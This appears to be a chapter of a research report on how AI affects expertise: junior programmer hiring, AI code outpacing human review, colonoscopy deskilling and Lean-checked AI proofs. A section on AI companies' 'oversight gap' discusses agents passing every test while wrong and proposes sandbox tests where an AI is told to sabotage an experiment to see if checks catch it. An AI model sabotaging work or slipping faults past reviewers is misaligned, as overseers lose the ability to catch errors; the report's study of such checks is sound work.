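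## Programming, where fewer juniors are hired and more code needs review

Programming has almost none of the protections that kept radiologists employed. A software company can let AI write its code, release it without an engineer's signature and hire no juniors. Beginners have usually learned the job by fixing small bugs and adding minor features, while a senior colleague read each change and commented on it. AI coding agents now do much of that work, and they produce so much code that senior colleagues have less time to comment on beginners' changes.

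### Young workers in American payrolls

The most closely watched evidence on junior hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or is being used for. Their main measure uses GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in each job. They then tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

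Among 22 to 25 year olds, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people who had exposed jobs in November 2022, there were now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if these jobs had grown as fast as the rest. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The economists found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

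The young workers' gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young people left or lost those jobs did not rise. For the supply of experts, reduced hiring is arguably worse than layoffs, because a programmer who loses a job has already learned something from it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand over whole tasks. There was no similar fall in occupations where users tend to work through tasks with the model, and workers over 40 in those occupations did slightly better than average. One possible reason is that AI substitutes for the textbook knowledge graduates bring but complements what senior workers have learned from practice. If so, firms would want more senior workers and fewer graduates.

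### Software developers

Developers are in the most exposed group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the payroll charts monthly, reports large declines in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth at all older ages. The first version of the study, in August 2025, found that employment among the youngest developers had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

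The modest declines among developers in their late twenties may partly result from earlier cuts in graduate hiring. Someone who was 24 when ChatGPT came out is now about 28, so a company that stopped hiring graduates in 2023 has fewer developers in their late twenties today. If hiring does not recover, then in the early 2030s the gap will reach the ages at which people become senior engineers. For now, the number of experienced developers is still growing.

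AI's part in this decline is harder to determine for developers than for most other workers. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and a change in American tax law that year stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of software development. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested such explanations by leaving out computer occupations, and then technology firms, and the overall gap barely changed. That is good evidence that programming alone does not produce the national pattern, but a test that excludes programmers can't explain why companies hired fewer young ones. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists attribute the "precipitous decline" among young developers to several causes.

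### How much of the gap comes from AI

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* mainly responds to the objection that interest rates explain the whole pattern. Iscenko and Curto Millet also examine that explanation in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026). Rates started rising eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and a firm short of money often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which hurts people looking for a first job.

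The economists reply that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. This answer is reasonable for the workforce as a whole, but their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of high rates on software start-ups.

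When they account for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline for exposed young workers becomes statistically significant only in 2024, so they concede that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. That seems plausible, because the models of early 2023 could do little of a junior's job.

Education is a more serious problem. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between the occupations.

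| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

The last estimate could be due to chance. Hardly anyone in the least exposed jobs has a degree, so the effect of AI is difficult to separate from anything else that has happened to graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people gain at university. The economists therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

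Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was already shifting relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT. This relative employment rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell back to its old level by late 2022. The fall should have stopped there if it were only a pandemic boom unwinding, but relative employment has since dropped by roughly another 17 points.

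ADP's clients are not typical of the American economy either. In a national Census Bureau survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new results, adds that the economists' estimates of changes within firms have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

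Other researchers' findings seem to conflict with theirs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025) found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

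*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés and job advertisements covering 285,000 American firms. It counts a firm as adopting AI if the firm advertised for people to integrate it. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Slower hiring explained most of the fall.

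These results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll sample in November 2022, so a large fall in their hiring barely changes totals for the whole workforce. The Danish study mainly followed people who already had jobs, so it would have missed most of the graduates whom nobody hired. It also used surveys from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were widely used. The comparison between firms measures junior hiring most directly, but firms that adopt AI quickly may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

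We can be fairly confident that American firms are hiring fewer beginners for jobs exposed to AI, including programming. AI probably explains part of the decline since 2024, but how much is still unclear, especially for programmers.

Student interest in computer science seems to be falling after a decade of growth. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American university departments, counted more than 170,000 undergraduates majoring in the subject in 2024, over twice as many as in 2014. In its autumn 2025 survey, 62% of the departments that responded reported falling undergraduate enrolment. Some students may have moved to new degrees in AI, and others may have reacted to the poor job market, whatever caused it. The smaller intake doesn't affect junior hiring today, because there are currently more graduates than first jobs and most students who started in 2025 will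 not graduate until 2029. But if firms wanted juniors again in 2030, they would have fewer new graduates to choose from.

### Learning a programming library with AI

Juniors who do find a job may learn less from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for making a program do several things at once, which was new to all of them. In the first task, they had to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of the programmers could use a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could fully solve both tasks. After at most 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz without AI on the skills the researchers thought people most need for checking AI-written code, such as reading code and finding faults in it.

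The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to debug Trio code.

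The averages hide large differences between ways of using the assistant, which the researchers identified by watching screen recordings.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
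| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took slightly less time. People who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. But these groups are tiny, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the programmers chose how to use the assistant. A curious programmer may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes.

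The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the difference lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment that retested 55 students two days later. By then, 41% of those who had used AI could not recall a single line of their submitted code, compared with 4% of those who had worked without it. Remembering a line doesn't mean understanding the program, but someone who remembers nothing of their own code will struggle to explain why it fails.

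AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation without AI, and by roughly a quarter more with it. Some of the extra gain remained a week later. Excluding the few students who admitted breaking the test's rules or were caught by proctors reduced AI's effect but didn't eliminate it.

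How students used the AI may explain why the results differ. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that the gains in that experiment were concentrated among students who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's work while they used it but made their later work without it worse, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

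A junior can probably use AI every day and still become a good programmer, provided they mostly ask it to explain things. The worry is that employers reward finished work, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the fastest way to finish was to hand everything over to the AI. Even juniors who mean to use AI mostly for explanations may rely on it more than they intended. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after the researchers gave stricter warnings.

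A manager may not notice whether a junior who uses AI is learning, because two people can produce the same code with AI while only one of them learns. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that does not enforce any limits on AI, and linked them to the entrants of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding people who use it to avoid practising. An employer could likewise check whether its juniors are improving by occasionally setting them a task without AI.

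### Twice as much code to review

Programmers usually propose changes to a company's software in a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague can comment on, approve or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

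The company took ten months to reach that point. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers estimate that AI raised output by between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The estimate is uncertain because much of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, whether or not they used the tools.

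The share of changes that engineers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. On that measure, quality survived the doubling.

But human review did not keep up. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The study gives the share of pull requests that received each kind of human review. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives approximate counts of each kind for every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025.

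| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, to almost as many as the company's entire earlier output. AI reviewers took on this work, and the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer gave about twice as many approvals without comment as before, while still writing about three reviews with comments a month. An approval without comment can still mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

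This makes the finding about reverted changes less reassuring. Engineers revert a change when someone notices that it has broken something, which usually happens soon. It may take them years to find a security hole or a design that makes the next feature harder to build, and they are less likely to find either one early when fewer people read the code. He and his colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

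Human review has also declined elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46% for other code.

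### The oversight gap at AI companies

The companies that build frontier models also depend on this kind of review. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of Google's new code has tripled since October 2024, and that human developers review it. In October 2026, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its progress from AI.

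A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term refers to AI systems helping researchers build their successors. His statement suggests that AI is speeding up research more than the earlier statement did, but both are compatible with people still being involved in nearly all of it.

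The 88% figure is reassuring about involvement, which is a weaker condition than supervision. An engineer who tells an agent what to build has steered the change, even if nobody reads the code. To know how well DeepMind supervises its code, we would also need to know how often reviewers read it closely and how many faults they miss.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines oversight of AI research as people understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by catching errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. The paper separates this gap from oversight capacity, which is how much oversight a company could achieve with the people and tools it has. A company with plenty of skilled reviewers still has an oversight gap if it is too rushed to use them.

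At the company He and colleagues studied, the need for oversight probably grew at least as fast as the code. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, and they were larger, but only about 1.7 times as many received a comment from a person. The gap between the oversight needed and the oversight done therefore widened, unless AI reviewers caught what people used to catch or the new code contained fewer mistakes, both of which are possible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists several ways AI could narrow the gap, including freeing researchers' time and leaving detailed logs that are easier to audit than a person's work.

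The paper compares this to the arrival of higher-level programming languages. Programmers stopped writing machine instructions, and their software still did roughly what they intended. This worked because compilers, which translate code into those instructions, follow fixed rules and rarely make mistakes. An AI agent has to guess what a vague request means, and it can guess wrong in a way that passes every test. Agents may eventually become reliable enough for the comparison to hold, but a company would need evidence of that before it stopped reading their code.

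To collect that evidence, the paper recommends that companies record how much human review each piece of AI output received and later count the defects. If unread code had no more defects than code of similar difficulty that an engineer had read closely, the company could safely move its reviewers to other work. The paper also proposes instructing an AI system to sabotage an experiment in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of the real working environment, to see whether the company's checks catch it. Companies could also report the number and seniority of their researchers, which would show whether people capable of review were becoming scarce.

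### Whether reviewing AI code can train juniors

If AI writes most of the code and people mainly review it, beginners could perhaps learn by reviewing. Software suits this kind of learning better than translation or radiology, because a junior who suspects a fault can check within minutes by running the program, while a radiologist may wait months to learn what a patient had.

Shen and Tamkin's results offer some support. The gap between the groups was smallest on questions about reading code, which people in both groups had done during the tasks. The two people who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood had the best scores. Two people are too few to prove much, but what they did looks much like careful review.

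Debugging is the weak point. The programmers without AI got better at it by making mistakes and finding the causes. As models improve, a junior who reviews AI code sees fewer mistakes. The easy bugs that beginners used to practise on disappear first, as ordinary texts did for translators, and the remaining ones are harder to spot.

Much of the reviewing that juniors might do also involves AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and only 1% had no experience of reviewing with AI. Asking AI to explain unfamiliar code is close to what the successful learners did. But 39% to 46% also had AI write review comments, which they then checked. A junior who starts from those comments misses practice in searching for faults, like a radiology trainee who looks first at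 the spot the software marked.

Incomplete checking may affect experienced developers too. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links it to developers losing their understanding of the code and their sense of ownership over it. The paper also finds that seniority doesn't reliably bring skill in working with AI, so a company can't assume its senior engineers know how to teach that skill. It does find that strong shared coding conventions offer an alternative to reading everything, because developers can understand unfamiliar code when they know how it should look. Juniors can learn these conventions, but deciding which ones are worth having takes experience building software.

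Juniors have also relied on code review to learn. A senior engineer's comment can explain why a solution that works is still a bad idea, which a beginner can't learn from tests. This feedback has declined in both sets of pull request data, and a junior whose change is approved without comment learns only that it was acceptable.

None of these studies followed beginners who learned mainly by reviewing code. A company could test this way of learning by having some new hires write code without AI for part of each week while others review AI-written code for the same number of hours. After a year, it would give both groups unfamiliar faulty programs to fix.

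A company could also make the review itself better practice. An agent can plant known bugs in a copy of a program for a junior to find, and the junior can check the answers after recording what they found. This restores the supply of easy mistakes at almost no cost. As with radiology teaching cases, the junior knows there is something to find, but the company can mix in programs with no planted bugs. A senior engineer still needs to discuss what the junior missed, and at the company in He and colleagues' study each reviewer already had twice as many pull requests to handle.

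## Colonoscopy, where trained doctors may have lost skill

Programmers who rely on AI from the start may never learn to find certain faults. People who already have a skill may also lose it, and the best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy. Doctors called endoscopists pass a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspect the lining as they withdraw the tube. They mainly look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove the ones they find.

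A single colonoscopy misses about a quarter of adenomas. Some never appear on the screen because of the shape of the bowel, while others appear but the doctor doesn't recognise them (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). Detection software mainly helps with the second problem, by drawing a green box on the live video around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor then decides what it is.

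The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Screening guidelines set a minimum of 25% in Europe and 35% in the United States, according to Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*. They also cite research in which each extra percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of interval cancer. The measure is rough because a doctor who finds only one of a patient's four adenomas gets the same credit as one who finds all four.

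### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in November and December 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The centres were part of a larger trial in which the date determined whether doctors worked with the software or without it.

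The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

| | Before, without AI | After, without AI | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

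The fall of 6 percentage points in unaided detection is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points, p = 0.009). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

Detection fell at all four centres, but unevenly among the doctors. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, though the men's fall could be chance. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but account for about two thirds of the overall fall. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since doctors who happened to have an unusually good autumn would probably have done worse in the winter anyway.

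Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. These are larger or more abnormal than other adenomas and more likely to become cancer. They are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest decline, but any extra adenomas the doctors overlooked were probably mostly small.

### Whether the doctors changed or the patients did

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload could have caused the fall. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the centres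 were doing fewer screening ones, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study.

The change in patients is harder to dismiss. Those examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't fully adjust for differences in those reasons, or for anything else that wasn't recorded.

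The results with the software on also suggest that the patients had changed. A few months earlier, these doctors had a detection rate of 28.4% without the software. In a randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34%, but with the software on they reached only 25.3%. If the patients from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas, detection would be low both with and without the software.

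Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation. Doctors in the randomised trials may also have become worse at working unaided, which would have made the software look better by comparison. If so, the true gain from the software would be smaller than a fifth, and a loss of skill could explain more of the Polish results.

Even if the doctors overlooked more adenomas, they may have searched less carefully rather than lost the ability to recognise them. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. In an eye-tracking study that several of the researchers' critics and supporters cite, endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when detection software was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's green boxes may keep waiting when it is off. The distinction makes no difference to the patient examined that day, but a careless habit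 is probably quicker to correct than a lost skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal that published the study, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who leave some of the spotting to software may spend more effort on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The Polish data can't confirm this, because the researchers did not have the time doctors spent on inspection. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

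### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. One of the researchers also co-wrote the Polish study.

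| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with more than 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after the software was removed as they had before it was introduced. The confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is unlikely. But the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest growths, where the Polish doctors' performance probably fell most.

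The two studies also tested doctors at different times, the Polish ones while they were still using the software on other days and the Norwegians after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the software, which would fit a change of habit better than a lasting loss of skill.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without the software. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues compared 4,712 patients over three years at one hospital, where half the examination rooms had the software. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived continued to improve in their unaided work, and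 the others neither improved nor declined.

This is evidence against a general loss of skill, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a small loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

The patients may not have been comparable either. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that these cancers averaged two centimetres across, so the software would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them. They consider unmeasured differences between the patients a more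 likely explanation. But if the patients examined without the software had more disease, doctors' unaided detection rates may look better than they should.

The Polish result therefore remains a reasonable warning, but the later studies make a large, lasting loss of skill less likely.

### What a decisive study would need

Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with the software and one without it, in random order. But a doctor who lost skill in the first period would start the second at a disadvantage. It would be cleaner to randomly assign some doctors to use the software for a year and others to work without it, and to test both groups unaided before, several times during, and after that year.

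The test should not depend on which patients happen to come in. In some trials, a second endoscopist examines the same patient immediately after the first, which shows how many adenomas the first one missed. Researchers could also show every doctor the same recorded examinations, with growths that a laboratory has already identified. The doctors would know whether they had been using the software, but the second endoscopist, the laboratory and anyone reviewing the recordings need not know.

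Such a trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. For a fall half that size, it would need about 3,400 in each group. The real numbers would be higher, because these estimates are based on every colonoscopy being independent, and results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

### Trainees who learn with the software on

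Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing doctors' current and past performance. Never-skilling is harder to detect because trainees have no earlier skill to compare against. Researchers must instead compare them with similar trainees who learned without the software, and these will become scarce if every training hospital adopts it. An experienced doctor who has lost skill may only need practice, but a doctor who never learned to search unaided has to be taught.

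The most direct evidence on trainees is encouraging. Orzeszko and colleagues compared the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each of six young endoscopists in Kraków performed after training. The three who had trained with detection software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. The software-trained doctors also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, more often (12.5% against 7.1%).

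The researchers suggest that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. This is plausible, and the trainees who had used the software did seem to spend about a minute longer on each inspection, although more than a third of the times were missing. But the study is weaker than its total of 6,000 patients makes it look, because it compares only three doctors with three others. Trainees' detection rates can range from 14% to 36% in ordinary training, so a 5-point gap could easily come from who was in each group or who taught them.

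Randomised trials have not answered the question. Altal and colleagues pooled five trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees and other less experienced doctors detected adenomas about 17% more often when the software was on. None of the trials tested the doctors without it afterwards. The less experienced Norwegians were later tested without the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better or worse than before they used it. But each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and the study had no comparison group that kept learning without the software, so we can't tell whether it slowed their progress.

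### Weighing the loss against the gain

*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* summarises an analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% and reduced the adenoma miss rate by 55%. Most of the extra adenomas found were tiny. The gain may be smaller in everyday work. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers about 17,600 colonoscopies, the detection rate was 29.5% with the software and 27.3% without it, a relative gain of 8%.

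If the Polish fall was entirely a loss of skill, but the software fully makes up for it whenever it is on, unaided detection would fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Detection with the software would be about 34% using the gain from the trials, or 31% using the gain from everyday work. A hospital would then need to use the software in about half of its colonoscopies to find as many adenomas as before, or in nearly three quarters with the smaller gain. If it used the software for every patient, it would find more than before. In the Polish data, however, detection was below its old level even with the software on.

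A one-point rise in the detection rate with software may also matter less than a one-point fall without it. Henry and East argue that the detection rate predicts cancer probably because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. Software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas even if the doctor inspects no more carefully, but a fall in unaided detection may mean the doctor is inspecting less carefully. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths. The software also leads doctors to remove more harmless growths, which adds cost and some risk.

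A hospital that always has the software on still needs doctors who can search without it. In the 28 trials, the software did not significantly improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can also lead to cancer. A doctor used to looking for green boxes is less likely to notice a lesion that the software fails to mark.

To detect and prevent this loss of skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking doctors' detection rates separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Patients examined in those sessions might not get the software's full benefit, so hospitals could do part of the practice on simulators or recorded examinations instead.

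## Mathematics, where a computer can check the proof

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language. Colonoscopy has no equivalent check, because nobody can be sure which growths the doctor and the software both missed. People can therefore accept proofs that none of them managed to find, and AI models now produce these in large numbers. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems on 6 October 2026. The AI had solved fewer than one in ten of the problems OpenAI tried, but specialists had failed for decades to solve some of the ones it did.

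### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Suppose someone wants to use it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. They can take the definitions of whole numbers and powers from Mathlib, a library that human experts check carefully. They then write the theorem as a line of code, followed by a proof. Each step has to follow by fixed rules from the definitions or from earlier steps. A small program called the kernel checks this, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

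Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, points out that people can export a proof and check it with independent software. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries more that Lean may verify a theorem other than the one its author intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, including zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a trivial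 proof of it.

A mathematician who knows Lean can spot such a slip in two lines of code. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. The start-up Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem says, and Xena's blogger has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. (A wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove.)

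OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic asked the same blogger to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the check went ahead only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

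The proof checker Lean can establish that a proof is valid even if nobody understands it. This was already true of proofs written by people. Lean (2026) describes how the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin made minor corrections and verified it without fully understanding it.

### Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force, which holds the nuclei of atoms together. Its predictions agree with experiments, but until 2026 nobody had proved that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four-dimensional spacetime. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof for the pure theory, which includes the carriers of the force but no matter. This is half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. The other half, the mass gap, concerns the lightest particle the theory allows and was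 still open in late November.

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. Five physicists and mathematicians examined the Yang–Mills manuscript. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones and whether the formal proof matched the written one. By 25 November, thirty days after the announcement, they had finished checking and accepted the result.

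The committee did not have to search for invalid steps, because Lean had already checked the proof. According to Douglas and colleagues, the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. A formal theorem of this kind lists properties that the constructed theory must have, and OpenAI's list was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

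A Lean expert with no background in quantum field theory would probably have missed the problem, because the code was valid and the theorem was true. Noticing it required knowing what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory and what else might fit a looser description. The committee's chair, David Gross, won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the prize problem. Few other people could have done the work, and the committee is now recruiting experts to check the further proofs it has received.

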